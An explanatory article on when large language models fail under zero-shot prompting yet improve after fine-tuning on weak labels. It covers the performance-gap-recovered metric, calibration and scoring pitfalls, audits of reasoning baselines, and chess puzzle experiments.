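# Tasks where zero-shot prompting fails but fine-tuning on weak labels helps

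## Zero-shot prompting, weak labels and the comparison between them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text competently but has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet.

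A researcher can prompt or fine-tune such a model to do a particular task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. A zero-shot prompt contains the case to be judged, with or without an instruction, and no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples paired with labels.

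Weak labels come from a source less accurate than the model could be at its best, such as a smaller model or a hurried annotator. A model trained on them picks up their mistakes to some extent. Even so, a strong model sometimes does a task badly when simply asked to do it, then does it well after fine-tuning on weak labels, at times better than the source of the labels. Checking whether this happened in a given experiment requires comparing a few scores, and reports of such experiments usually omit one of them.

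### The three-step experiment

Most later work follows the design of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers had no such systems to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the more capable system. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had taken roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

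1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then predicts labels for examples outside its training set, and these predictions, errors included, are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues read as roughly everything the model knows about the task.

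They ran this on 22 public language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the prediction of human preferences between chatbot replies. The language datasets matter most here. The team turned each into a yes/no task with equal numbers of both answers, so that guessing scores 50%, and split it in half. The supervisor learned from the correct labels of one half and labelled the other with probabilities, rather than the plain yes or no a human annotator would give. The team stopped training the student at the point where it agreed best with held-out weak labels, so no correct label entered its training directly. For fine-tuning, they also replaced the model's usual output layer, which can produce any word, with one that has only two outputs, so a fine-tuned student cannot give an answer in the wrong form.

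The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as it would have done with correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, including the mistakes, scores 0. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (2019), plain training on the weak labels, which the team calls "naive" fine-tuning, typically gave a PGR of about one half on the language tasks. Adding a training term that the team calls the confidence loss raised this to nearly 0.8. The term rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label.

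EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, reproduced OpenAI's basic finding with a supervisor of half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) and a student of eight billion (Llama 3 8B). PGR was positive on 21 datasets. On four others, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had near-perfect scores, which left no gap to recover. PGR is negative when the student scores below its supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student trained with a confidence loss under a GPT-2 supervisor had a PGR of −10.76% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that PGR is not meaningful when the supervisor beats the ceiling.

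### The score that PGR leaves out

PGR has a more basic defect for the present question. All three of its scores come from fine-tuned models, so the formula leaves out how well the large model does when it is merely prompted. Prompting needs no labels, which makes it the simplest alternative to the whole procedure and the obvious comparison. EleutherAI's write-up, for instance, shows that the student beats its supervisor but gives no zero-shot score for the student, so readers can't tell whether fine-tuning beats prompting.

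Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, whatever the same large model scored zero-shot. Now let that zero-shot score vary:

| Zero-shot score | PGR | Student minus zero-shot | Share of the distance from zero-shot to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | +25 points | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.5 | +5 points | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.5 | −5 points | −0.50 |

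If the prompted model scores 50% on a balanced yes/no task, it is guessing, and fine-tuning on labels that are wrong 40% of the time has raised its accuracy to 75%, a gain that needs explaining. If it scores 70%, it was already ten points better than its supervisor before fine-tuning, and the weak labels added only five more. If it scores 80%, fine-tuning on the weak labels lowered its accuracy by five points, and a researcher with this model should have just used a prompt. Burns and colleagues found this last case among their chess results. Someone who reads only the PGR cannot tell these three cases apart.

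The middle column of differences shows the gain over prompting, which is the strong student's score after fine-tuning on weak labels minus the same model's zero-shot score. Testing the claim that prompting fails but weak labels help requires both scores, measured in the same way on the same test examples. To support the claim, the weak-label score must be higher by more than chance would produce. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a five-point gain is probably real, but a one-point gain may well be due to chance.

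In the mild case, zero-shot prompting does worse than the student fine-tuned on weak labels. In the strict case, it also does no better than the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60% and the large model scores 70% zero-shot, anyone who tries the prompt can see that the large model is more capable than its supervisor. If the large model scores only 50%, they would wrongly conclude that it isn't. The pattern is interesting mainly because of the strict cases, and most of what follows depends on how many of the reported cases are strict.

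Neither case determines the PGR. In the example above, a student that only copied its supervisor would rise from 50% to 60%, ten points above prompting, with a PGR of zero. So a study can show that weak labels beat a prompt without showing that the student outperformed its supervisor, or the reverse.

The difference also appears in published results. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports its students' scores before fine-tuning, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions. OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, scored 73.8% untrained and 74.7% after fine-tuning on weak labels from a one-billion-parameter model of the same family. That supervisor scored 43.1%, and the ceiling was 81.2%. The usual formula gives a high PGR of 0.83, but the gain over prompting is only 0.9 points. The seven-billion-parameter model in the same family has almost the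 same PGR, 0.85, but a gain of 4.2 points. *Trust Functions* accounts for this by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's (the last column of the table above), which gives 12.2% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 48.3% for the seven-billion-parameter model.

Six of their students were larger than their supervisor. All six scored at least 16 points above it before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on plain weak labels then added between 0.9 and 6.6 points. If the untrained scores come from prompts without solved examples, all six are mild cases and none is strict. The supervisors here were small models with no training on the task, whereas the supervisor in the OpenAI design is trained on correct labels. This makes strict cases harder to find, because the large model would have to score as low as a much smaller model that is also untrained.

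*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) also tries to repair the measure, by adding an "outperforming ratio" that compares the student with the same strong model fine-tuned on a limited set of correct labels. A ratio below 1 means that fine-tuning on the correct labels worked better than fine-tuning on the weak ones. This is a sensible check where a few correct labels exist, but it too compares one fine-tuned model with another.

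### Prompting and fine-tuning on seven language tasks

Burns and colleagues ran the comparison with prompting on seven of their 22 language datasets. Three test moral judgement, one tests whether a model can tell if an answer to a science question is correct, and the others test reading and common sense. The team wrote one simple prompt for each dataset. For the science questions, they told the model that a question and an answer would follow, and asked it to reply with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The few-shot version adds five labelled examples.

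They first used correct labels for both five-shot prompting and fine-tuning, to see how well prompting could work. Zero-shot and five-shot accuracy were both poor for most model sizes but rose sharply towards the top of the range, and for the largest models five-shot prompting rivalled fine-tuning on many of the tasks. They then filled the five-shot prompt with labels from a weak supervisor. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but it improved as the supervisor got stronger. With small students, five-shot prompting with weak labels was clearly worse than naive fine-tuning on weak labels. With the largest students it matched or beat naive fine-tuning, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better.

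So on these tasks, weak-label training beats prompting mainly for small and medium-sized models, and its advantage shrinks as models grow. This is probably the most useful single reference point on the question, but it is coarse. The curves are averages over seven tasks, so they can hide a task on which the prompt fails completely if it works well on others. The team also tried only one prompt wording per task. And a low score is harder to interpret for a small model than for GPT-4, because the small model may be unable to do the task with any prompt.

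Few-shot prompts with weak examples have also helped on tasks that require a worked solution rather than a yes or no. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) gave the 70-billion-parameter model Llama2-70b four solved mathematics problems, picked at random from a weaker model's output and possibly wrong, and had it solve the training problems itself. They kept only the problems where its final answer matched the weak model's, and fine-tuned on these. With the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2b as supervisor, this first stage of training beat naive fine-tuning on all the weak solutions by 26.99 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Here a prompt brought out ability that naive fine-tuning had not. Yang and colleagues describe a strong model as one that often already has the knowledge a task needs, though nobody has yet fully drawn it out. That may be true of Llama2-70b,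 but defining a strong model this way assumes one of the explanations that such an experiment should test.

### Exposure during pretraining

Burns and colleagues doubt that their own prompting results will generalise, because many of the language tasks probably appeared in some form in the models' training data. Online forums, for example, contain many simple science questions followed by answers. Burns and colleagues conjecture that such exposure helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model is likely to have seen.

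If they are right, popular benchmarks overstate how well prompting works, and zero-shot failures that weak labels can repair should be more common on tasks that people rarely write about. They left this conjecture for future work to test. The nearest evidence comes from image recognition. In the conference version of the study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for DINO, a newer model pretrained without category labels. A simple classifier trained on DINO's internal representations with AlexNet's labels reached a PGR of about 0.4 to 0.6. Weak labels can therefore work without prior exposure to labelled examples. DINO cannot be prompted, so the experiment does not show whether the lack of such exposure would have hurt prompting more.

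The seven-task results all come from base models that OpenAI had in 2023. Prompted accuracy was still rising steeply among the most capable of those models, and the leading models of 2026 are much more capable, so prompting has presumably caught up with naive weak-label training on ordinary benchmarks for many more models since then. The 2023 curves should not be used to estimate how capable a model must be for prompting to catch up on an unfamiliar task.

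### Three possible explanations

Even a large gain over prompting does not show what caused it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on labels that it had produced itself, and its score rose from 43.1% to 49.0%, almost to the 49.6% that correct labels gave. This improvement did not require a better-informed teacher.

Fine-tuning may teach the model the expected form of the answer and which question to answer, without changing how it judges individual cases. It may instead bring out knowledge from pretraining that the zero-shot prompt failed to elicit. Or the weak labels, despite their errors, may teach the model something new about the task.

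## What a failed zero-shot prompt does and does not show

A zero-shot score depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as on the model. A low one can have at least five causes:

- The model gives a right answer in a form that the scorer rejects, such as "Correct" where the scorer accepts only "True".
- The model favours one answer word whatever the question, perhaps because the word is common in its training text.
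- The prompt leaves the task underspecified, so the model answers a different question from the one behind the labels.
- The answer needs intermediate reasoning, and the prompt leaves room only for a one-word verdict.
- The model lacks the ability.

Only the last is a lack of capability. A researcher can often fix the other four by changing the prompt or the scorer, without training. Fine-tuning on weak labels can fix them too, so it may show a large gain over prompting even when the model already had the ability.

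### A model that calls everything false

Suppose a model reads four claims and answers "True" or "False" to each. The scorer compares the probabilities of the two words, usually as log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of P("True") / P("False"). Log-odds above zero mean "True" is more likely.

| Claim | Log-odds for "True" | Probability of "True" | Answer with the cut-off at 0 | Answer with the cut-off at −1.2 |
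|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | −0.5 | 38% | False | True |
| B (true) | −0.8 | 31% | False | True |
| C (false) | −1.6 | 17% | False | False |
| D (false) | −2.0 | 12% | False | False |

With the usual cut-off at zero, the model labels every claim false and scores 50%, the same as guessing. But both true claims have higher log-odds than both false ones, so any cut-off between −1.6 and −0.8 gives 100%. The model separates these true and false claims, but it is biased towards the word "False" by about the same amount on every claim.

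Unlike accuracy, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the cut-off lies. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The table has four pairs of a true and a false claim, and the true claim scores higher in each, so the AUROC is 1.0. Adding the same constant to every score would not change it. Accuracy can also be high when AUROC is low. If 90% of the claims in a test are false, a model that gives every claim the same low score has an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance.

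Four claims are too few to prove anything, since random scores would rank them perfectly one time in six. But on a test of realistic size, accuracy near 50% with a high AUROC means the model can tell the cases apart but the cut-off is in the wrong place. If the weak supervisor scored 60% on such a test, the task would look like a strict case, because the large model with the uncorrected prompt would score below its supervisor.

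### Calibration

Choosing the best cut-off directly requires correct labels, but Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimate it without any. They replace the test case with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and record the model's probability for each answer. An unbiased model would give every answer the same probability, so they correct for bias by dividing each answer's probability on a real case by its probability on the content-free input. With two answers, this is the same as moving the cut-off to the log-odds of the content-free input. The result depends on how accurately that input measures the bias. In the example above, if "N/A" has log-odds of −1.2, the corrected scores are +0.7, +0.4, −0.4 and −0.8, and all four answers are right. If it has log-odds of −0.6, claim B is still classified as false and accuracy is 75%.

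The correction raised the zero-shot accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews, which sorts news stories into four topics, and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia, which has fourteen categories. Anyone who fine-tuned GPT-3 on weak DBPedia labels and compared the result with the uncorrected 22.0% would credit the labels with nearly 38 points that the correction gains without them. Part of the bias comes from how common the answer words are. GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, although the test has equal numbers of each.

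One failed correction doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Calibration left GPT-3 at 57.8% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but a related correction in *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) raised the same model from 56.0% to 64.3%. That correction also lowered a smaller GPT-3 model from 55.2% to 48.7%, so corrections can reduce accuracy too.

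### Right answers in the wrong words

Holtzman and colleagues were after a different problem, which arises when a scorer picks whichever listed option the model finds most probable. In their example, someone wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. Little is left for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may win. They call this surface form competition. Their remedy scores each option by how much more probable the question makes it:

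$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:"})}$$

Changing the scoring rule raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. The same change lowered its accuracy on ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%. A researcher who tried only one of the two rules could therefore have reported a failure on either dataset, depending on the rule.

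*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition of this kind cannot change the prediction when the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Adding all of it to the runner-up would raise that option to 0.35, still below 0.40.

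A single typing error in a prompt can move most of the probability away from the allowed answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reported that zero-shot prompting of Llama 3 base models was often no better than guessing on three benchmarks, even with a highly optimised prompt. Their prompts ended in the words "I think this Claim is", and the model was supposed to continue with "True" or "False". Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in a January 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, found that the prompt format in the published code had a stray space at the end. Llama models read text in chunks called tokens, and a word's token normally includes the space before it. A separate token for a space is therefore rare, except before numbers. Given "The capital of France is" plus a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres from Spain instead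 of "Paris". Most of the likeliest next tokens after the benchmarks' zero-shot prompts were also numbers.

The scorer could still compare "True" with "False", but the model assigned low probability to both. Removing the space improved accuracy a little for zero-shot prompts and more for few-shot prompts with random labels. Because the zero-shot gain was small, the space doesn't explain why the zero-shot scores were near chance.

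The two groups' results differed more on another task, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, while Wen and colleagues measured about 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that differences in prompt format may be part of the reason. Their many-shot prompt with correct labels reached about 78%, compared with 80% in the earlier paper. The gap that better elicitation could close was therefore about three points instead of fifteen, though the model was the same.

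### Tasks that the prompt does not specify

Wen and colleagues also built a task that a model cannot get right from the prompt alone. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the word "sun", and labelled that poem as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their method, which fine-tunes a model on its own labels, did no better than guessing. If the prompt had stated the rule, the model would only have had to spot a word, which a 70-billion-parameter model can surely do. Even quite noisy labels would also reveal the rule, and fine-tuning on them would look like a large gain in skill.

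This failure is harder to see in real tasks. Labels for "helpful" or "morally wrong" follow a particular set of annotator guidelines, which a one-line prompt rarely includes. The remedy is to put the guidelines in the prompt. Sometimes nobody can write the rule down, and then labels have an advantage over instructions, but they still supply information about what is being asked.

### Room to reason, and base or chat models

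A prompt that ends just before the word "True" or "False" makes the model decide within the computation for a single token. A model asked whether 17 × 24 = 418 may fail under that condition but succeed when it can first write 340 + 68 = 408. Both scores are useful. If the fine-tuned student also answers in one token, comparing it with the one-token prompt shows what training changed, and the score with reasoning shows whether training was necessary.

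A model that is allowed to reason also needs enough tokens to finish. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, and on hard problems the model often reached the limit before giving a final answer. The scorer looked for the final answer in a box, so it marked these attempts wrong however good the reasoning was.

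Zero-shot results also depend on whether the model is a base model or a chat model. A chat model has had further training to follow instructions, with a template of special markers around each message. Using a template with a base model can lower its score, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) cites earlier work in which base models did significantly better without one. A chat model is more likely to answer in the requested form, but its score doesn't measure what the base model can do, because companies train chat models on large numbers of human labels. Chat models can also do poorly zero-shot. On Wen and colleagues' three benchmarks, they did much worse than base models fine-tuned on labels the base models had generated themselves. For a study that fine-tunes a base model, a chat model's score is useful only as a second comparison.

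### Audits of untrained baselines

In 2025, many papers reported that reinforcement learning had greatly improved language models' reasoning. In this training, the model attempts problems and a reward makes successful attempts more likely. Unlike weak labels, the labels in these experiments are usually correct, but the papers' claims also rest on comparing the model with its performance before this training.

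Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers against official scores and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported far too low a score for the untrained model, and in quite a few, the trained model scored below the untrained model's properly measured score. They list ordinary fixes: the right answer format, better extraction of answers, the recommended sampling temperature (which sets how random the output is), the same token limit and a few solved examples.

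One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. Rewards for format alone raised it by 16.4 points, and correct rewards by 28.8. The untrained model scored about 49% in that paper, but 64.3% in the auditors' standardised evaluation. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be roughly 6 points for random rewards, 1 for format and 13 or 14 for correct ones.

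That subtraction is not quite fair, because a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. Checking this would require scoring both models in the same way, which can't be done without the trained weights. The auditors asked researchers to release those weights. Their audit shows that several papers gave too little evidence for their claims, but not that the training had no effect.

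In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran trained and untrained models on one standardised setup. For 1.5-billion-parameter models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, most of the reported improvements on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, fell within the starting model's range across random seeds. Across nine models, the standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points on the small tests. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware by up to 8. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. In their tests, reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math base models produced real gains, but the trained models often still scored below the instruction-tuned versions.

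Some of the remaining gain comes from learning the answer format. *No Free Lunch* (2025), which trained models on their own confidence instead of correct answers, attributes most of the gain in the first 20 training steps to answers in the correct format. But format doesn't always explain all of the gain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that faulty rewards still helped on tasks where the model was already strong, even when the test questions had not leaked into its training data.

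### When a model lacks the ability

One way to look for a hidden ability is to sample the model many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The untrained model solved each problem at least once in 64 random attempts, and 23.5% of single attempts succeeded. Testing only the answers made from the most likely tokens would have suggested that the training had taught the model to solve all 29. Repeated sampling is useless for yes/no questions, because random guessing gets 75% of them right at least once in two tries. Those questions need a ranking measure such as AUROC instead.

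Even many failed prompts are weaker evidence than one successful prompt, since a better prompt may exist. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens rather than the tunable numbers of a soft prompt. They proved that deciding whether a hard prompt of reasonable length makes a given model do a given task well enough is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running it, but no known method finds a working prompt, or rules one out, quickly in every case.

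The proof builds special transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) in which a suitable prompt exists exactly when a certain logic puzzle has a solution. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that good prompts are hard to find for Llama 3 on a benchmark. It does mean that there is probably no efficient, general way to tell when no prompt will work.

Yu and colleagues also proved two limits on prompts. A prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the average error over a sufficiently long answer. When the answer is longer than the question, a prompt that is far too long can drown out the question. Neither theorem explains why a model fails to give a one-word label.

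In a small experiment on 90 competition problems, telling four models to give a strict proof step by step did not change the number of problems any of them solved, which is surprising given how much such scores normally vary between runs. Prompts condensed from each problem's solution raised one seven-billion-parameter model from 12 solved to 42, but they gave away the main idea of the solution, so this doesn't measure what the model could do unaided.

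### A minimum standard

A claim that prompting failed should come with at least the following:

1. The share of answers that the scorer could not read, or the probability that fell outside the permitted answers.
2. AUROC or calibrated accuracy beside plain accuracy, for any task with fixed answers.
3. Several prompt wordings, at least one of which states the labelling rule in full, in the format that suits the model.
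4. A version that lets the model reason before it answers, with a token limit it seldom reaches.
5. The same test examples and the same scorer for the prompted and the fine-tuned model, with repeated runs wherever the output is random.

The researchers can choose the wording by its agreement with held-out weak labels, but should not choose it by its score on the test set. Burns and colleagues decided when to stop training in the same way, so the comparison gives prompting and fine-tuning the same information. With ten candidate wordings, a standard statistical bound shows that about 1,200 labelled examples are enough to estimate every wording's agreement with those labels to within five points, with 95% confidence. For a search over all prompts of up to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, Yu and colleagues' general bound requires about 780,000 examples for the same guarantee, so a fresh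 test set is the practical safeguard.

A model that still scores near chance under these conditions has failed with those prompts, and its low AUROC means a misplaced cut-off is unlikely to be the reason. The model may still have the knowledge the task requires, but no one has found a prompt that elicits it.

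## Chess move prediction

A chess position usually has around thirty legal moves, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 50% on the yes/no tasks. A model can also name an illegal move or write something that isn't a move, so prompting can fail in more ways on chess than on the language tasks. Published zero-shot scores range from strong to exactly zero, and much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers wrote down the position.

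### The puzzle experiment

Burns and colleagues took their puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle is a position with a winning sequence of moves, and the model has to produce the first move. The input is the whole game up to that point in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual format for recording games. One easy example ends after White's 22nd move, which puts a rook on c1. The answer is "Qxc1+", in which Black's queen takes the rook with check. If White's bishop then takes the queen, Black's rook checkmates on the back rank.

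The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, then labelled another 50,000 with the move to which it gave the highest probability. The student trained on those labels and was tested on 5,000 more puzzles. Each label is a single move, without the probabilities that supervisors supplied on the language tasks. The student writes its move as text, so it can still answer in the wrong format, unlike a student in the yes/no experiments.

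PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks. It fell partly because a larger model has a higher ceiling, and so a wider gap to recover. But the students' accuracy also levelled off with size and, judging from the curves, may eventually decline.

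Small steps in model size between supervisor and student worked better than large ones, so the experiments also tested bootstrapping. The supervisor labels puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labels 50,000 new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on through two intermediate models to the final student. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, and the largest students gained most. Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling, where small steps had no such advantage.

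### A strong zero-shot baseline

Burns and colleagues also tested the models on the same puzzles without fine-tuning and call the result a strong baseline, so their experiments do not show that prompting fails on chess. Zero-shot accuracy rose with model size, and fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors made some models less accurate than they had been zero-shot. The paper plots these scores but does not give the numbers, so the exact gain over prompting cannot be calculated.

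The reason is probably that the models had seen so many chess games in pretraining. GPT-4's pretraining data included games in PGN format, restricted to players rated 1800 Elo or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. Such a model has learned to continue a list of moves that breaks off mid-game, so the bare input is already close to an ideal prompt. This fits the team's conjecture that exposure during pretraining helps prompting, though one task cannot confirm it.

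### Training on easy puzzles

A companion experiment used correct labels, but only on easy puzzles. A weak supervisor tends to get easy cases right and hard ones wrong, so the experiment shows what a student could learn from just the supervisor's reliable labels.

Lichess rates puzzles in the same way as players, by treating each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. In the Elo system, the chance that a solver succeeds is

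$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{puzzle}} - R_{\text{solver}})/400}}$$

where each R is a rating. Someone rated 1800 should solve a puzzle rated 1000 about 99% of the time and a puzzle rated 2000 about 24% of the time.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. Even models trained only on puzzles rated 800 or lower did well on the full test set, and on average the fine-tuned models beat the zero-shot baseline. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more, well above the training range, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher the fine-tuned models only matched the baseline or did slightly worse.

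Fine-tuning can beat prompting on some of these puzzles, at least with correct labels, but not on those where prompting presumably works worst. Ratings are an imperfect guide to which puzzles those are, because a rating covers the whole sequence of moves while the model gives only the first, and a puzzle that people find easy may be hard for a model.

### The move a player would make

Fine-tuning may help because the prompt and the labels specify different tasks. A game record contains the moves that people played, including mistakes, whereas the solution to a puzzle is the best move. A base model that continues the record may be predicting what a player rated 1800 or more would do next. Fine-tuning may mainly change which task the model performs, rather than how well it judges positions.

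This explanation alone doesn't account for what Burns and colleagues found, which is that switching to "the best move" helped most on the easy puzzles. If the model imitated 1800-rated players perfectly, it would already solve nearly all of those, and the switch would help most on the hard puzzles, which such players usually miss.

The explanation could still be right with some added assumptions. The model may imitate players badly enough to have room for improvement on easy puzzles, and it may be unable to find the hard moves however it interprets the task. Training only on easy puzzles may also have taught it to favor short, obvious tactics, which would explain the slight loss on the hardest puzzles.

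It seems more plausible at the outset that training on fifty thousand puzzles only teaches the model to expect a winning combination in every position. In an ordinary game, most positions don't have one, and nobody tells the players when one exists. This expectation would help only where the model can find the move once it looks for it.

PGN has header lines for the players' names and ratings, so a prompt can ask for a stronger player's move. In 2023 the security researcher Carlini got good play from a language model with no chess fine-tuning, using a game record whose headers named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and gave ratings of 2900 and 2800. He thought the high ratings didn't matter very much, but said he hadn't measured their effect. If he is right, asking for a stronger player's move is not enough to get the best move. This is less surprising because some models trained on game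 records outplay the players in those records, so a model prompted for ordinary play won't necessarily make the mistakes ordinary players make. A clean test would compare zero-shot accuracy on the same puzzles with the headers, without them, and with a sentence saying that the position contains a winning move.

### Prompts that list the pieces

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used Lichess puzzles, but their prompt leaves out the earlier moves of the game. It gives the side to move, the castling rights and a few other details, then lists every piece with its square, as in "a1 Rook; c1 Bishop; g1 King". The model has to reply with a move. This format is much rarer on the internet than PGN.

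The untrained models, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all scored 0.0%, even with the best of three sampling settings. The supervisors did no better until the researchers fine-tuned them briefly on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers. Each student then trained on 50,000 unfiltered moves from its supervisor. The scores below are percentages, except for PGR, which is calculated from the other columns.

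| Student | Untrained | Supervisor | Student on weak labels | Student on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.0 | 28.5 | 37.0 | 52.9 | 0.35 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 28.5 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 27.0 | 36.3 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 33.7 | 37.0 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 0.95 |

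Every row is a strict case, since the prompted student scores below its supervisor. Qwen3-14B gains 38.1 points over its prompted score when fine-tuned on labels from a supervisor that is right on about one puzzle in fourteen.

A score of zero is too low to be explained by bad chess alone, since a model that picked legal moves at random would get about 3%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that the untrained models often failed to produce a valid move at all, but they give no figure for this. Their chess results also don't include a few-shot prompt or a prompt in PGN, either of which might have raised the baseline a good deal.

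The weak labels in this comparison were about as accurate as the supervisor, so about 93% of those used for the Qwen students were wrong. Yet replacing them all with correct answers raised Qwen3-14B's score only from 38.1% to 39.9%. The student can't have learned many best moves from labels that were so rarely correct. It could have learned how to write a move, and perhaps how to work out which moves are legal from a list of pieces, since wrong moves can still be legal. It may then have chosen among those moves using what it already knew about chess.

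Qwen3-4B reached 27.0% after training on 50,000 weak labels, of which only about 3,450 were correct. In another experiment, the same model reached only 4.0% after training on 5,000 correct labels. The number of correct labels therefore cannot explain most of the gain. The amount of training might explain it, since with 128 puzzles per update, one pass through 50,000 puzzles takes about 390 updates, while one pass through 5,000 takes about 39.

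In the smallest training runs, which used 500 puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B still scored practically zero, whether the labels were correct or came from the supervisor. But 500 puzzles make only four updates per pass, which may be too few to teach a model anything. These scores therefore don't rule out the answer format as the problem, even though a few hundred examples might seem enough to learn a format.

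Correct labels mattered more for the OLMo students. Replacing weak labels with correct ones raised OLMo2-13B from 38.3% to 54.5%, even though its weak labels were right far more often than Qwen's. This 16-point gap came from errors in the weak labels or from their lack of information about better moves. A control with random legal moves as labels would show how much of each family's gain does not depend on the supervisor's chess judgement.

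The paper focuses mostly on filtering. The researchers trained a small network on puzzles with correct answers to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each of its moves is right. They kept only the 50,000 moves the network rated most likely to be correct. About 95% of the moves kept from the Qwen supervisor were correct, and Qwen3-14B trained on them reached 44.1%, compared with 39.9% when trained on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles. When the researchers replaced the wrong moves with the official answers, the score fell slightly to 43.6%, so the advantage came mainly from which puzzles the filter chose.

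The selection method chose easier puzzles. Picking random puzzles of the same difficulty helped the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter students but not the larger two, so ease alone doesn't explain the result. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also checked the "wrong" moves with Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, and it often rated them above the official answer. Scoring by exact match can therefore understate how well a prompted or fine-tuned model plays.

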